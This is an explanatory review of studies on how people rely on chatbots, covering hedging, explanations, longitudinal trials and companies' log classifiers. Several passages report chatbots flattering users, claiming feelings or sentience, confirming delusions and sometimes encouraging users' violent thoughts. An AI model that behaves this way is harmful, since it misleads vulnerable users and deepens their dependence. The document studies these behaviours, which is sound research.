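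Accuracy rose overall, so the expressions of doubt must have prevented more mistakes than they caused. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues attributed the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, although people still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

The opening phrase of an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports reliance rates of 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The difference between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

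Hedging can improve reliance only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. The lower confidence that participants reported also gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging.

### Explanations and sources

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues published the law-school test experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. They found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Researchers had hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes, because a bad reason should reveal a wrong answer. The explanations in the experiment came from older systems built for a single task, whereas chatbots explain their answers by default and in fluent prose.

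*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with text from modern chatbots. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented model called Theta gave the right answer half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well Theta had justified its answer.

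| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rating of the justification (right answers / wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 / 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 / 5.44 |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Participants thought explanations for wrong answers were as good as those for right ones. With sources, they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but they rated sources alone lower than explanations.

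The acceptance rates for wrong answers overstate overreliance because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. This is also why people who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

The best design depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people were right most often with sources alone (53% of the time, against 51% with both sources and explanations). If people behaved the same way with a model that was right nine times out of ten, they would be right 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone, because the explanations would mostly persuade them of true things. The design that does best in a test with many planted errors can therefore differ from the one that works best in practice. Sources alone may still be preferable where accepting a single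 error could do serious harm.

Sources reduced overreliance even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Participants got 60.1% of questions right when they opened a source and 49.2% when they did not, but people who open sources may be more careful in general. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more believable, which would be a problem if the sources were unreliable. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues note that earlier research has found inaccurate and even invented sources in chatbots' answers.

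Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, more than two thirds, but the populations given were 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not plan the contradictions or assign them at random, so the difference may partly reflect the three questions involved.

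### Making people think first

Another approach is to change the task so that people must think before using the advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these "cognitive forcing functions". In one, people decided before they saw the AI's recommendation. In another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

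Showing advice only on request may do little to prevent overreliance when people nearly always request it. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants in Study 3 had to ask for the advice, and did so for an average of 5.3 out of six questions. They answered 11% of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to 2%, compared with 7% and 1% in Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments with different people.

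Ashktorab and colleagues included three forcing designs in an experiment on writing customer-support conversations. The designs improved the overall quality of the finished text, but did not significantly reduce the damage from the model's invented information. With only 34 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Overreliance may also be harder to reduce in writing than in yes-or-no decisions. Someone choosing between their own answer and the AI's must at least notice that the two differ, whereas a writer can include both without noticing.

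Requiring people to use a verification button, as in the Penn State experiment on false health information, may help more than prompting them to reflect, because it gives them new evidence.

None of these remedies was tested in the field, with people using the design for their own purposes and researchers checking the results. Shaw and Nave suggest running such studies with financial apps and online health platforms. Companies that run chatbots could do this more easily than universities because they can show different designs to different users, but they would also have to find out which answers were wrong. Microsoft recommends first-person expressions of doubt in its design guidance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their own system's users.

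## Trials that follow people for days or weeks

Some effects of using a chatbot take longer than an hour to appear. People may get into the habit of asking it first, grow attached to it, get bored with it, or spend less time with friends. In a longitudinal study, researchers look for such changes by measuring the same people several times over days or weeks. In a longitudinal trial, they also assign people at random to different chatbots or topics.

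A single session can exaggerate an effect that depends on novelty and miss one that grows slowly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of effect in one trial. In it, 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers randomly varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model joked, simulated emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user.

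To control this behaviour, the researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to it, then added or subtracted that pattern while the model wrote its replies. The setting ran from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking), and 0 left the model unchanged. The setting works like the dose in a drug trial, and users can't easily undo it by asking the model to behave differently. The table compares people whose model had a positive setting with those whose model had a negative one.

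| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Difference with a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
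| Belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

A single-conversation experiment would have found the 11-point advantage but missed its decline. It would probably also have missed the change in beliefs about consciousness. When Kirk and colleagues, in a separate study, gave 1,506 people one conversation and questioned them a month later, the relationship-seeking model had made no significant difference to those beliefs. Most people in the longer trial still did not think AI was conscious.

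Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week in all groups, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. It rose slightly faster with relationship-seeking models. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people in a separate study who had only one conversation. The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, and some of this may be politeness. Relationship-seeking models did not get significantly more goodbyes on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model.

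Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern found in some addictions. They put 23% of participants in this category. They estimated that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The category describes the direction of a person's wanting and liking ratings over time and is not a clinical diagnosis.

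Most of these effects were largest at a moderate setting of about 0.5, and people liked the most effusive model less. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a setting of about 0.28 without steering.

### Dropout, reminders and changing models

Participants can drop out at each extra session, and those who leave may be the ones the system has harmed. Suppose a companion chatbot makes 30 of 100 people lonelier, and 15 of those 30 quit the study. Of the 85 who remain, 15 (18%) are lonelier. If a plain chatbot makes 20 of 100 people lonelier and nobody quits, its rate will be 20%, and it will look worse than the companion chatbot.

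Money and reminders keep people in a study. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial with five daily sessions, paid participants $20 an hour plus $4 for finishing. Each session stayed open for 22 hours, during which participants got three reminders. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, a loss of 9.75%. Another 40 started the first session without completing it, so the loss among everyone who started was about 13%. In a study of habits, however, researchers who send reminders can't tell whether people would have come back without them.

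Dropout is much higher in studies that simply survey users and follow up later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. About a year later, only 439 of them (37%) answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected statistically for who returned, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the 743 who didn't.

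Similar dropout rates across groups are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups, but they analysed only people who finished. Their results therefore describe people willing to talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) lost 15.7% of the people assigned to chatbots and 10% of those assigned to none. They kept the dropouts in the analysis by using the answers those people had already given, which works if those answers capture whatever made them leave.

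The system can also change during a study. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, the researchers had to retrain one of the chatbot's models, and the chatbot temporarily lost access to the app in which participants recorded their meals. Researchers have even less control when they study a commercial product. A study that followed ChatGPT users through late April 2025 would have included the few days when a sycophantic update was live before OpenAI withdrew it.

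Researchers can avoid this by using one fixed version of the model. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which anyone can download and keep. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, but it was more than a year old when they ran their experiments between January and April 2026.

### Repeated exposure and personalisation

Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations or let users enter facts about themselves. In a preregistered trial, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such a chatbot creates more attachment and overreliance than one that starts afresh each time. The 992 people in the final analysis had a 15- to 20-minute conversation each day about a set topic, such as personal boundaries or how to repair a strained relationship.

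The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The first had no personal information, the second received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.

Before the main trial, the team ran a two-day pilot with 119 people to check the technology. They read the conversations and found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content, so they rewrote its instructions for all three groups and tested the new version internally. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it means the trial tested a calmer model than the original. A developer that skipped the pilot might have released the original model, and the trial's results would be weak evidence of that model's effects.

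In the main trial, people felt closer to the chatbot by about 0.15 points with each session, or 0.6 points between the first day and the fifth. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness also rose by about 0.14 points per session in all groups. Personalisation had no significant effect on closeness. The questionnaire group averaged 0.06 points higher than the group without personalisation, and the memory group 0.03 points higher. People noticed the personalisation, so subtlety does not explain why it had no significant effect.

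Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation, but their evidence on exposure is weaker. They randomised personalisation, but everyone had five sessions, and there was no group with one session or none. Closeness may have risen because of the repeated conversations, because the topic changed each day, or because people became used to the questionnaire. The trial was also designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

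The groups did differ in a few ways. Both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session. The memory chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, so the researchers suggest that its instructions on how to personalise may have been responsible. This shows how hard it is to vary only one feature of a chatbot. The memory group's disclosures also increased faster over the five days, as measured by an automated count of personal details in their messages, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did.

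After the trial, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The questionnaire group did not show the same decline. Akbulut and colleagues speculate, though they did not test this, that a chatbot working from a profile seems more like a machine and so competes less with human advisers.

### The paperclip task

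After the fifth conversation, Akbulut and colleagues measured overreliance with a task unrelated to relationships. Participants listed uses for a paperclip, believing they would earn 10 cents for each plausible use, up to twenty, and another $2 if all twenty were plausible. They could open a window with twenty suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router or scratching off a lottery ticket. The other ten were supposed to be impossible, such as slicing a loaf of bread or extending a wifi signal. The measure of overreliance was the number of impossible suggestions on a person's final list.

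Personalisation had no significant effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted. The memory group accepted 0.12 more than the group without personalisation, and the questionnaire group accepted 0.17 more. The margins of error make an increase of much more than half a suggestion out of ten unlikely. The memory group also accepted about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions, which would be a benefit in this task if the effect is real. However, that result came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple tests.

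The task is precise, but its construct validity is questionable. Adding a doubtful suggestion carried no penalty unless the person was on course for twenty good answers, so some people may have padded their lists with uses they didn't believe in. A few of the "impossible" uses are also debatable. For example, a magnetised paperclip can replace a compass needle. Everyone saw the same prepared suggestions, so the task tested whether trust from the earlier conversations carried over to a different kind of question, not whether people accepted bad advice about their relationships.

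The researchers gave the task only once, so the finding about repeated exposure does not extend to overreliance. They could have tested whether five days of conversation made people less careful by giving the task to some participants on the first day and to others on the last.

### Assigned features and chosen hours

A longitudinal trial usually produces comparisons between the groups researchers assigned and between heavy and light users of the chatbot. A paper with "randomised" in its title may report both, but random assignment protects only the comparisons between assigned groups from systematic differences that existed before the trial.

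*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week randomized trial of 981 people by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. OpenAI analyzed ChatGPT usage in parallel.

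According to the study's revised abstract, neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The researchers assigned the engaging voice at random, so if the people who used it had become lonelier than the others, they could have attributed the difference to the voice. They didn't assign hours of use, so the loneliness may have come before the heavy use. Losing a job could also cause both, by giving someone more free time and fewer colleagues.

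Heavy use can appear to cause loneliness even when the chatbot has no effect. Suppose 500 of 1,000 participants are lonely when a trial begins, and the chatbot doesn't change that. Among the lonely, 300 become heavy users, compared with 100 of the others. At the end, 75% of heavy users are lonely (300 of 400), but only 33% of light users are (200 of 600). Someone who saw only those percentages might conclude that heavy use more than doubles the risk of loneliness.

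Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. This does not account for changes during the study, such as a breakup in the second week that leaves a participant both lonelier and keener to talk. A better test would randomise the amount of use, for instance by limiting some people to ten minutes a day. Ibrahim and colleagues did a simple version of this, in which some people had twelve conversations and others none.

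The same caution applies to explanations of why an effect occurs. In a trial with 183 people, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) examined anthropomorphism as a link between chatbot use and its social effects. Researchers can randomly assign who uses a chatbot, but not how human each person finds it. People who see it as more human may also differ in other ways, such as wanting company more.

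### Advice, well-being and relationships

One conversation can affect what people do later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the UK who each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned to answer more questions.

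Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also gave suggestions to people who had talked about hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed these. Giving the model personal information raised the figure for people who had discussed a problem from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers did not observe what participants did, and some participants may have exaggerated to please the researchers.

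Following advice is overreliance only if the advice is bad, and the team used an automated filter to check every reply and replace harmful ones. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. More worryingly, people were about as likely to follow advice when the stakes were high as when they were low. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% followed it.

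The advice did not make people feel better than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being (by 0.09 units). At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, which was within the margin of error. In both groups, people who followed the suggestions reported greater improvement than those who ignored them, but they may have been more motivated to improve their lives anyway.

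About 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety. The rate was similar in every group, including the one that discussed hobbies. A study with no control group might have reported this worsening as harm from AI advice.

Kirk and colleagues also found no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health, with a precise estimate (0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations), and no significant effect on social health. They randomised the topic of conversation as well. People who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed UK politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The political conversations may have helped, since the emotional group did no worse than people who had only one conversation.

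Ibrahim and colleagues studied relationships with other people more closely. In their longest experiment, 1,364 Americans either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot twelve times in three weeks or had no chatbot conversations. The chatbot conversations covered topics where approval might be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Earlier experiments on sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition. Ibrahim's team created one by having a second model remove approving language from the chatbot's replies.

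| Outcome after three weeks | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with social interactions, out of 7 | 5.51 against 5.70 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Preference for close people over the chatbot for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (*d* = 0.19) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
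| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

The *d* in the table is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. The result for social satisfaction is the most striking, but it needs to be replicated because the researchers had labelled that measure exploratory in advance. The result also comes from comparing two chatbots. The team tracked satisfaction every week, but the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. The trial therefore gives better evidence about flattery than about whether talking to chatbots in general makes people less satisfied with their friends.

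Some AI systems may improve social well-being a little. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an app called Flourish with university students, found that those who had the app were less lonely and had a stronger sense of belonging, though the effects were very small (0.03 and 0.04 in standardised units). Unlike the general chatbots in the other trials, Flourish was designed to improve well-being.

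### Where the trials agree and conflict

| Trial | People and length | What the researchers randomised | Largest or clearest difference | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992, five days | Type of personalisation | Advice uptake after the first session | Closeness, impossible suggestions accepted |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text or voice; type of conversation | None | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use |
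| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Relationship-seeking; topic; memory | Seeing the model as a friend | Emotional and social health, from relationship-seeking |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302, one chat and a follow-up | Problem or hobby; style of advice | Reported advice-following | Well-being at follow-up |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Social satisfaction, preference for human advice | Time with others, mood |

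Across the trials, a chatbot's design could change what people thought of it within weeks, but its effects on their general well-being were small or undetectable. No trial found that a design feature made people spend less time with others. Memory and personal information also mattered less than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues found that memory had no effect on how appealing the model was or on people's health, though it made the model seem slightly more like a friend.

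Fang and colleagues found no effect of design on emotional dependence, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking increased attachment. These results are compatible because a pleasant voice differs from a model that claims to have feelings. Fang's study could also easily have missed an effect as small as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found on social satisfaction. If Fang's three modes had equal groups of 327, a simple comparison of two of them would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

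The trials conflict more clearly over what happens with time. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt increasingly understood by theirs over three weeks. But Kirk and colleagues found that the sense of being understood declined in all groups, by 1.7 points out of 100 per week. Trial length alone can't explain the difference, because Ibrahim's trial lasted three weeks and Kirk's lasted four. Kirk's participants also had shorter conversations with a different model, and about half of them discussed politics. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Until someone varies them within one trial, it would be unwise to assume that attachment either grows or fades with use.

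### Paid chats and voluntary use

Researchers in these trials made most of the decisions about when participants talked to a chatbot, what about and for how long, which people make for themselves outside a study. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they set the topics and told the model to keep to them. Ibrahim and colleagues required at least seven exchanges per conversation and paid a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions. The bonus gave participants a reason to continue even if they found the chatbot tiresome, and they had to stop when a session ended even if they wanted to keep talking.

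Paying participants to talk to an AI every day also gives most of them an unusual habit. Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants beforehand and found that 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. A trial with a representative sample estimates how taking up this habit would affect the average person. People who already have the habit may respond quite differently, and they are the people companies and regulators most need to know about.

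Fixing the schedule can also hide a harm. Suppose a warm, flattering chatbot is harmless for ten minutes a day but leads some people to use it for three hours, and they become miserable because they lose sleep and time with other people. A trial that gives everyone ten minutes will find no harm, because it prevents the longer use that causes it. This limits what we can conclude from the precise null result for emotional health in Kirk's trial. A trial could avoid the problem by randomising the chatbot's manner, letting people use it as much as they like, and comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of how long each person used it.

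## Usage logs and surveys of deployed chatbots

Usage logs are companies' records of people's ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies have language models label them for signs such as dependence on the chatbot. Some companies also survey the same users and compare their answers with the labels.

### How companies label conversations

Researchers begin by writing down what counts as a sign of the problem. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, rated each one on several four-level scales. Their scale for "reliance and dependency" runs roughly as follows:

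| Level | What the conversation suggests |
|---|---|
| None | The chatbot is one tool among many, and the user manages normally without it |
| Mild | The user checks with it out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but copes |
| Moderate | The user struggles to function without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
| Severe | The user cannot get through the day without it |

In a random sample of conversations, someone who has fifty conversations a week gets fifty times the weight of someone who has one, so a study that aims to count people should sample users instead.

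A fast, cheap model discards conversations that are clearly irrelevant, such as most requests to fix code. Sharma and colleagues' screening model also discarded just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the problems they were studying.

A stronger model reads the remaining conversations and labels them according to written instructions. Labelling messages one at a time can exaggerate problems in long conversations. If a model wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 100 messages has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Heavy users may look worse partly because they write more. Researchers can reduce this problem by having the model judge each conversation as a whole.

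People also label a sample by hand to check the model. In the Claude study, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass on all those that people had not rated severe.

Finally, the researchers combine the labels into rates. To protect privacy, they may save only the labels and never look at the text. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations and has a model summarise each group without quoting anyone at length. Such protections make mistakes harder to find, since researchers can't read a puzzling conversation. They also apply only to the study, not to other uses of the conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading some ChatGPT users' prompts, including sensitive ones,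 to improve OpenAI's models.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Alongside the randomised trial with MIT, OpenAI analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 automated classifiers. Five look for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. If a conversation triggers one of these, narrower classifiers look for details, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name.

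The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on at least one day.

A pop-up survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users and other respondents gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The groups differed more in their conversations, where power users triggered every classifier more often, and some classifiers more than twice as often.

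Emotional use was also very uneven among the power users. Phang and colleagues examined about 6,000 who spoke mainly English and found that most of them triggered most classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Regular emotional use appeared only in the top tenth, and a few people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. An average would have hidden this group. Because the sample included only power users, the result does not establish what share of all ChatGPT users this group represents.

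Over the three months of the study, emotional signs stayed level or declined for most power users and increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives had caused the increases.

The survey offers some evidence of the classifiers' construct validity. Among the roughly 400 respondents who held enough of their conversations in English, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. However, people chose whether to answer, and the survey appeared only on the website, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones.

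The logs alone could have been misleading about the effect of voice. In a preliminary set of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers were triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice chats as in text chats. But when researchers assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice produced more emotional conversations. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want such conversations tend to choose voice.

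### How many users are attached

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company is concerned about people whose exclusive attachment to the model comes at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. According to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. At that figure, 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week. The number over a year could be much larger, depending on how many of the same people are counted each week.

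A trial could not have produced this estimate, because a random group of 981 users, the size of the MIT and OpenAI trial, would contain only one or two such people. Rare problems are also hard to count in logs, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result.

Suppose a company has one million users, 0.15% of whom are attached in this sense, and a classifier that correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. These error rates are invented.

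| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | about 4,990 | about 6,340 |
| Not flagged | 150 | about 993,510 | about 993,660 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 21% of the flagged users are attached to the chatbot, so if the company messaged all of them about their attachment, it would be wrong about nearly four in five. If it reported the share of users flagged as the rate of attachment, its figure would be 0.63%, more than four times the true rate.

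A company that knows its classifier's error rates can correct the figure:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.634% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.15%. The correction depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the true figure is 0.15% and the company assumes a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the corrected estimate will be 0.26% when the real rate is 0.6%, and 0.04% when it is 0.4%. To measure a false alarm rate of 0.5% to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would have to check about 19,000 unaffected users by hand.

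OpenAI's post does not give its classifiers' error rates, so readers cannot judge how far the true figure may be from 0.15%. The company calls its analysis initial and says the estimates may change materially.

OpenAI's label is also open to dispute. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which found that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The label is therefore best read as a warning sign rather than a diagnosis.

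### Deference and false beliefs in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for a wider problem that they call situational disempowerment. They count a person as disempowered if they have false beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. It is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation could have one of these effects.

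| Type of potential | What it means | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The conversation could give the user false beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to Claude | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on their values | Claude makes many decisions across the user's life |

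The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, occurring in about 1 conversation in 1,300 (0.076%). The other two each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

The overall rates are low partly because people use Claude so much for programming. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of these had moderate or severe potential of any type, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health.

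The potential for a chatbot to disempower a user is much weaker evidence of harm than a user accepting a planted error. For example, someone who has Claude write a difficult message to their sister may be delighted with the result. The researchers make a similar point about doctors, whose authority gives them the potential to disempower patients even when they use it well.

Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted or acting on a false belief. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people may not notice the harm or return to tell Claude about it. False alarms, however, would make the figures too high. For example, the second most common pattern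 flagged by a classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them was users making Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant.

The logs also contained uses that an experimenter probably wouldn't have thought to test. Some people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending each one. Companies find such patterns only if they look for them. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for psychological distress.

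As in the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, users liked some of the riskier replies. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Such potential also became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but different people may have started giving feedback.

### Comparing rates between companies and surveys

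For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not.

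About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, according to an internal OpenAI document described in a *New York Times* report and summarised in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). ChatGPT's users may well want more advice than Claude's, but the difference between the two companies' figures could also arise if OpenAI defined advice more loosely than Anthropic, which excluded requests for general information or opinions.

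Surveys usually give much higher figures than logs. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who had used generative AI said they had used it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Anthropic had earlier classed only 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional. These figures are compatible because the survey counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who has a hundred conversations with a chatbot, three of them about a bereavement, would count as an emotional user in the survey, but only 3% of their conversations would count as emotional in the logs.

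### Donated chat logs

Companies control access to their chatbot logs, so independent researchers have begun asking users to donate their own chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The researchers recruited some participants through a support group and others through journalists who had covered their cases.

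The team read samples from all the logs and developed 28 labels for behaviors such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model then applied the labels to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its agreement with the researchers was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers' agreement with one another was slightly higher, at 0.61, so some of the labels were hard even for people to apply.

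The 19 users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had signs of sycophancy. Some users told the chatbot that they were thinking about violence, and about a third of the time it encouraged them. One of the users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Researchers could not ethically set out to produce cases like these in an experiment, and a trial of a thousand people would probably not include one.

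These percentages don't show how common delusional conversations are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had suffered harm and excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. They also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so they cannot tell which chatbot behaviors are specific to delusional conversations. Conversations tended to run much longer after a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, but the romantic interest could be a cause of heavy use or a result of it.

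An important advantage of donated logs over a company's anonymous ones is that researchers can find out more about the donors. Journalists had investigated the real events behind some of the logs, and a parallel study interviewed many of the same people. Both the reporting and the interviews supported what was in the transcripts.
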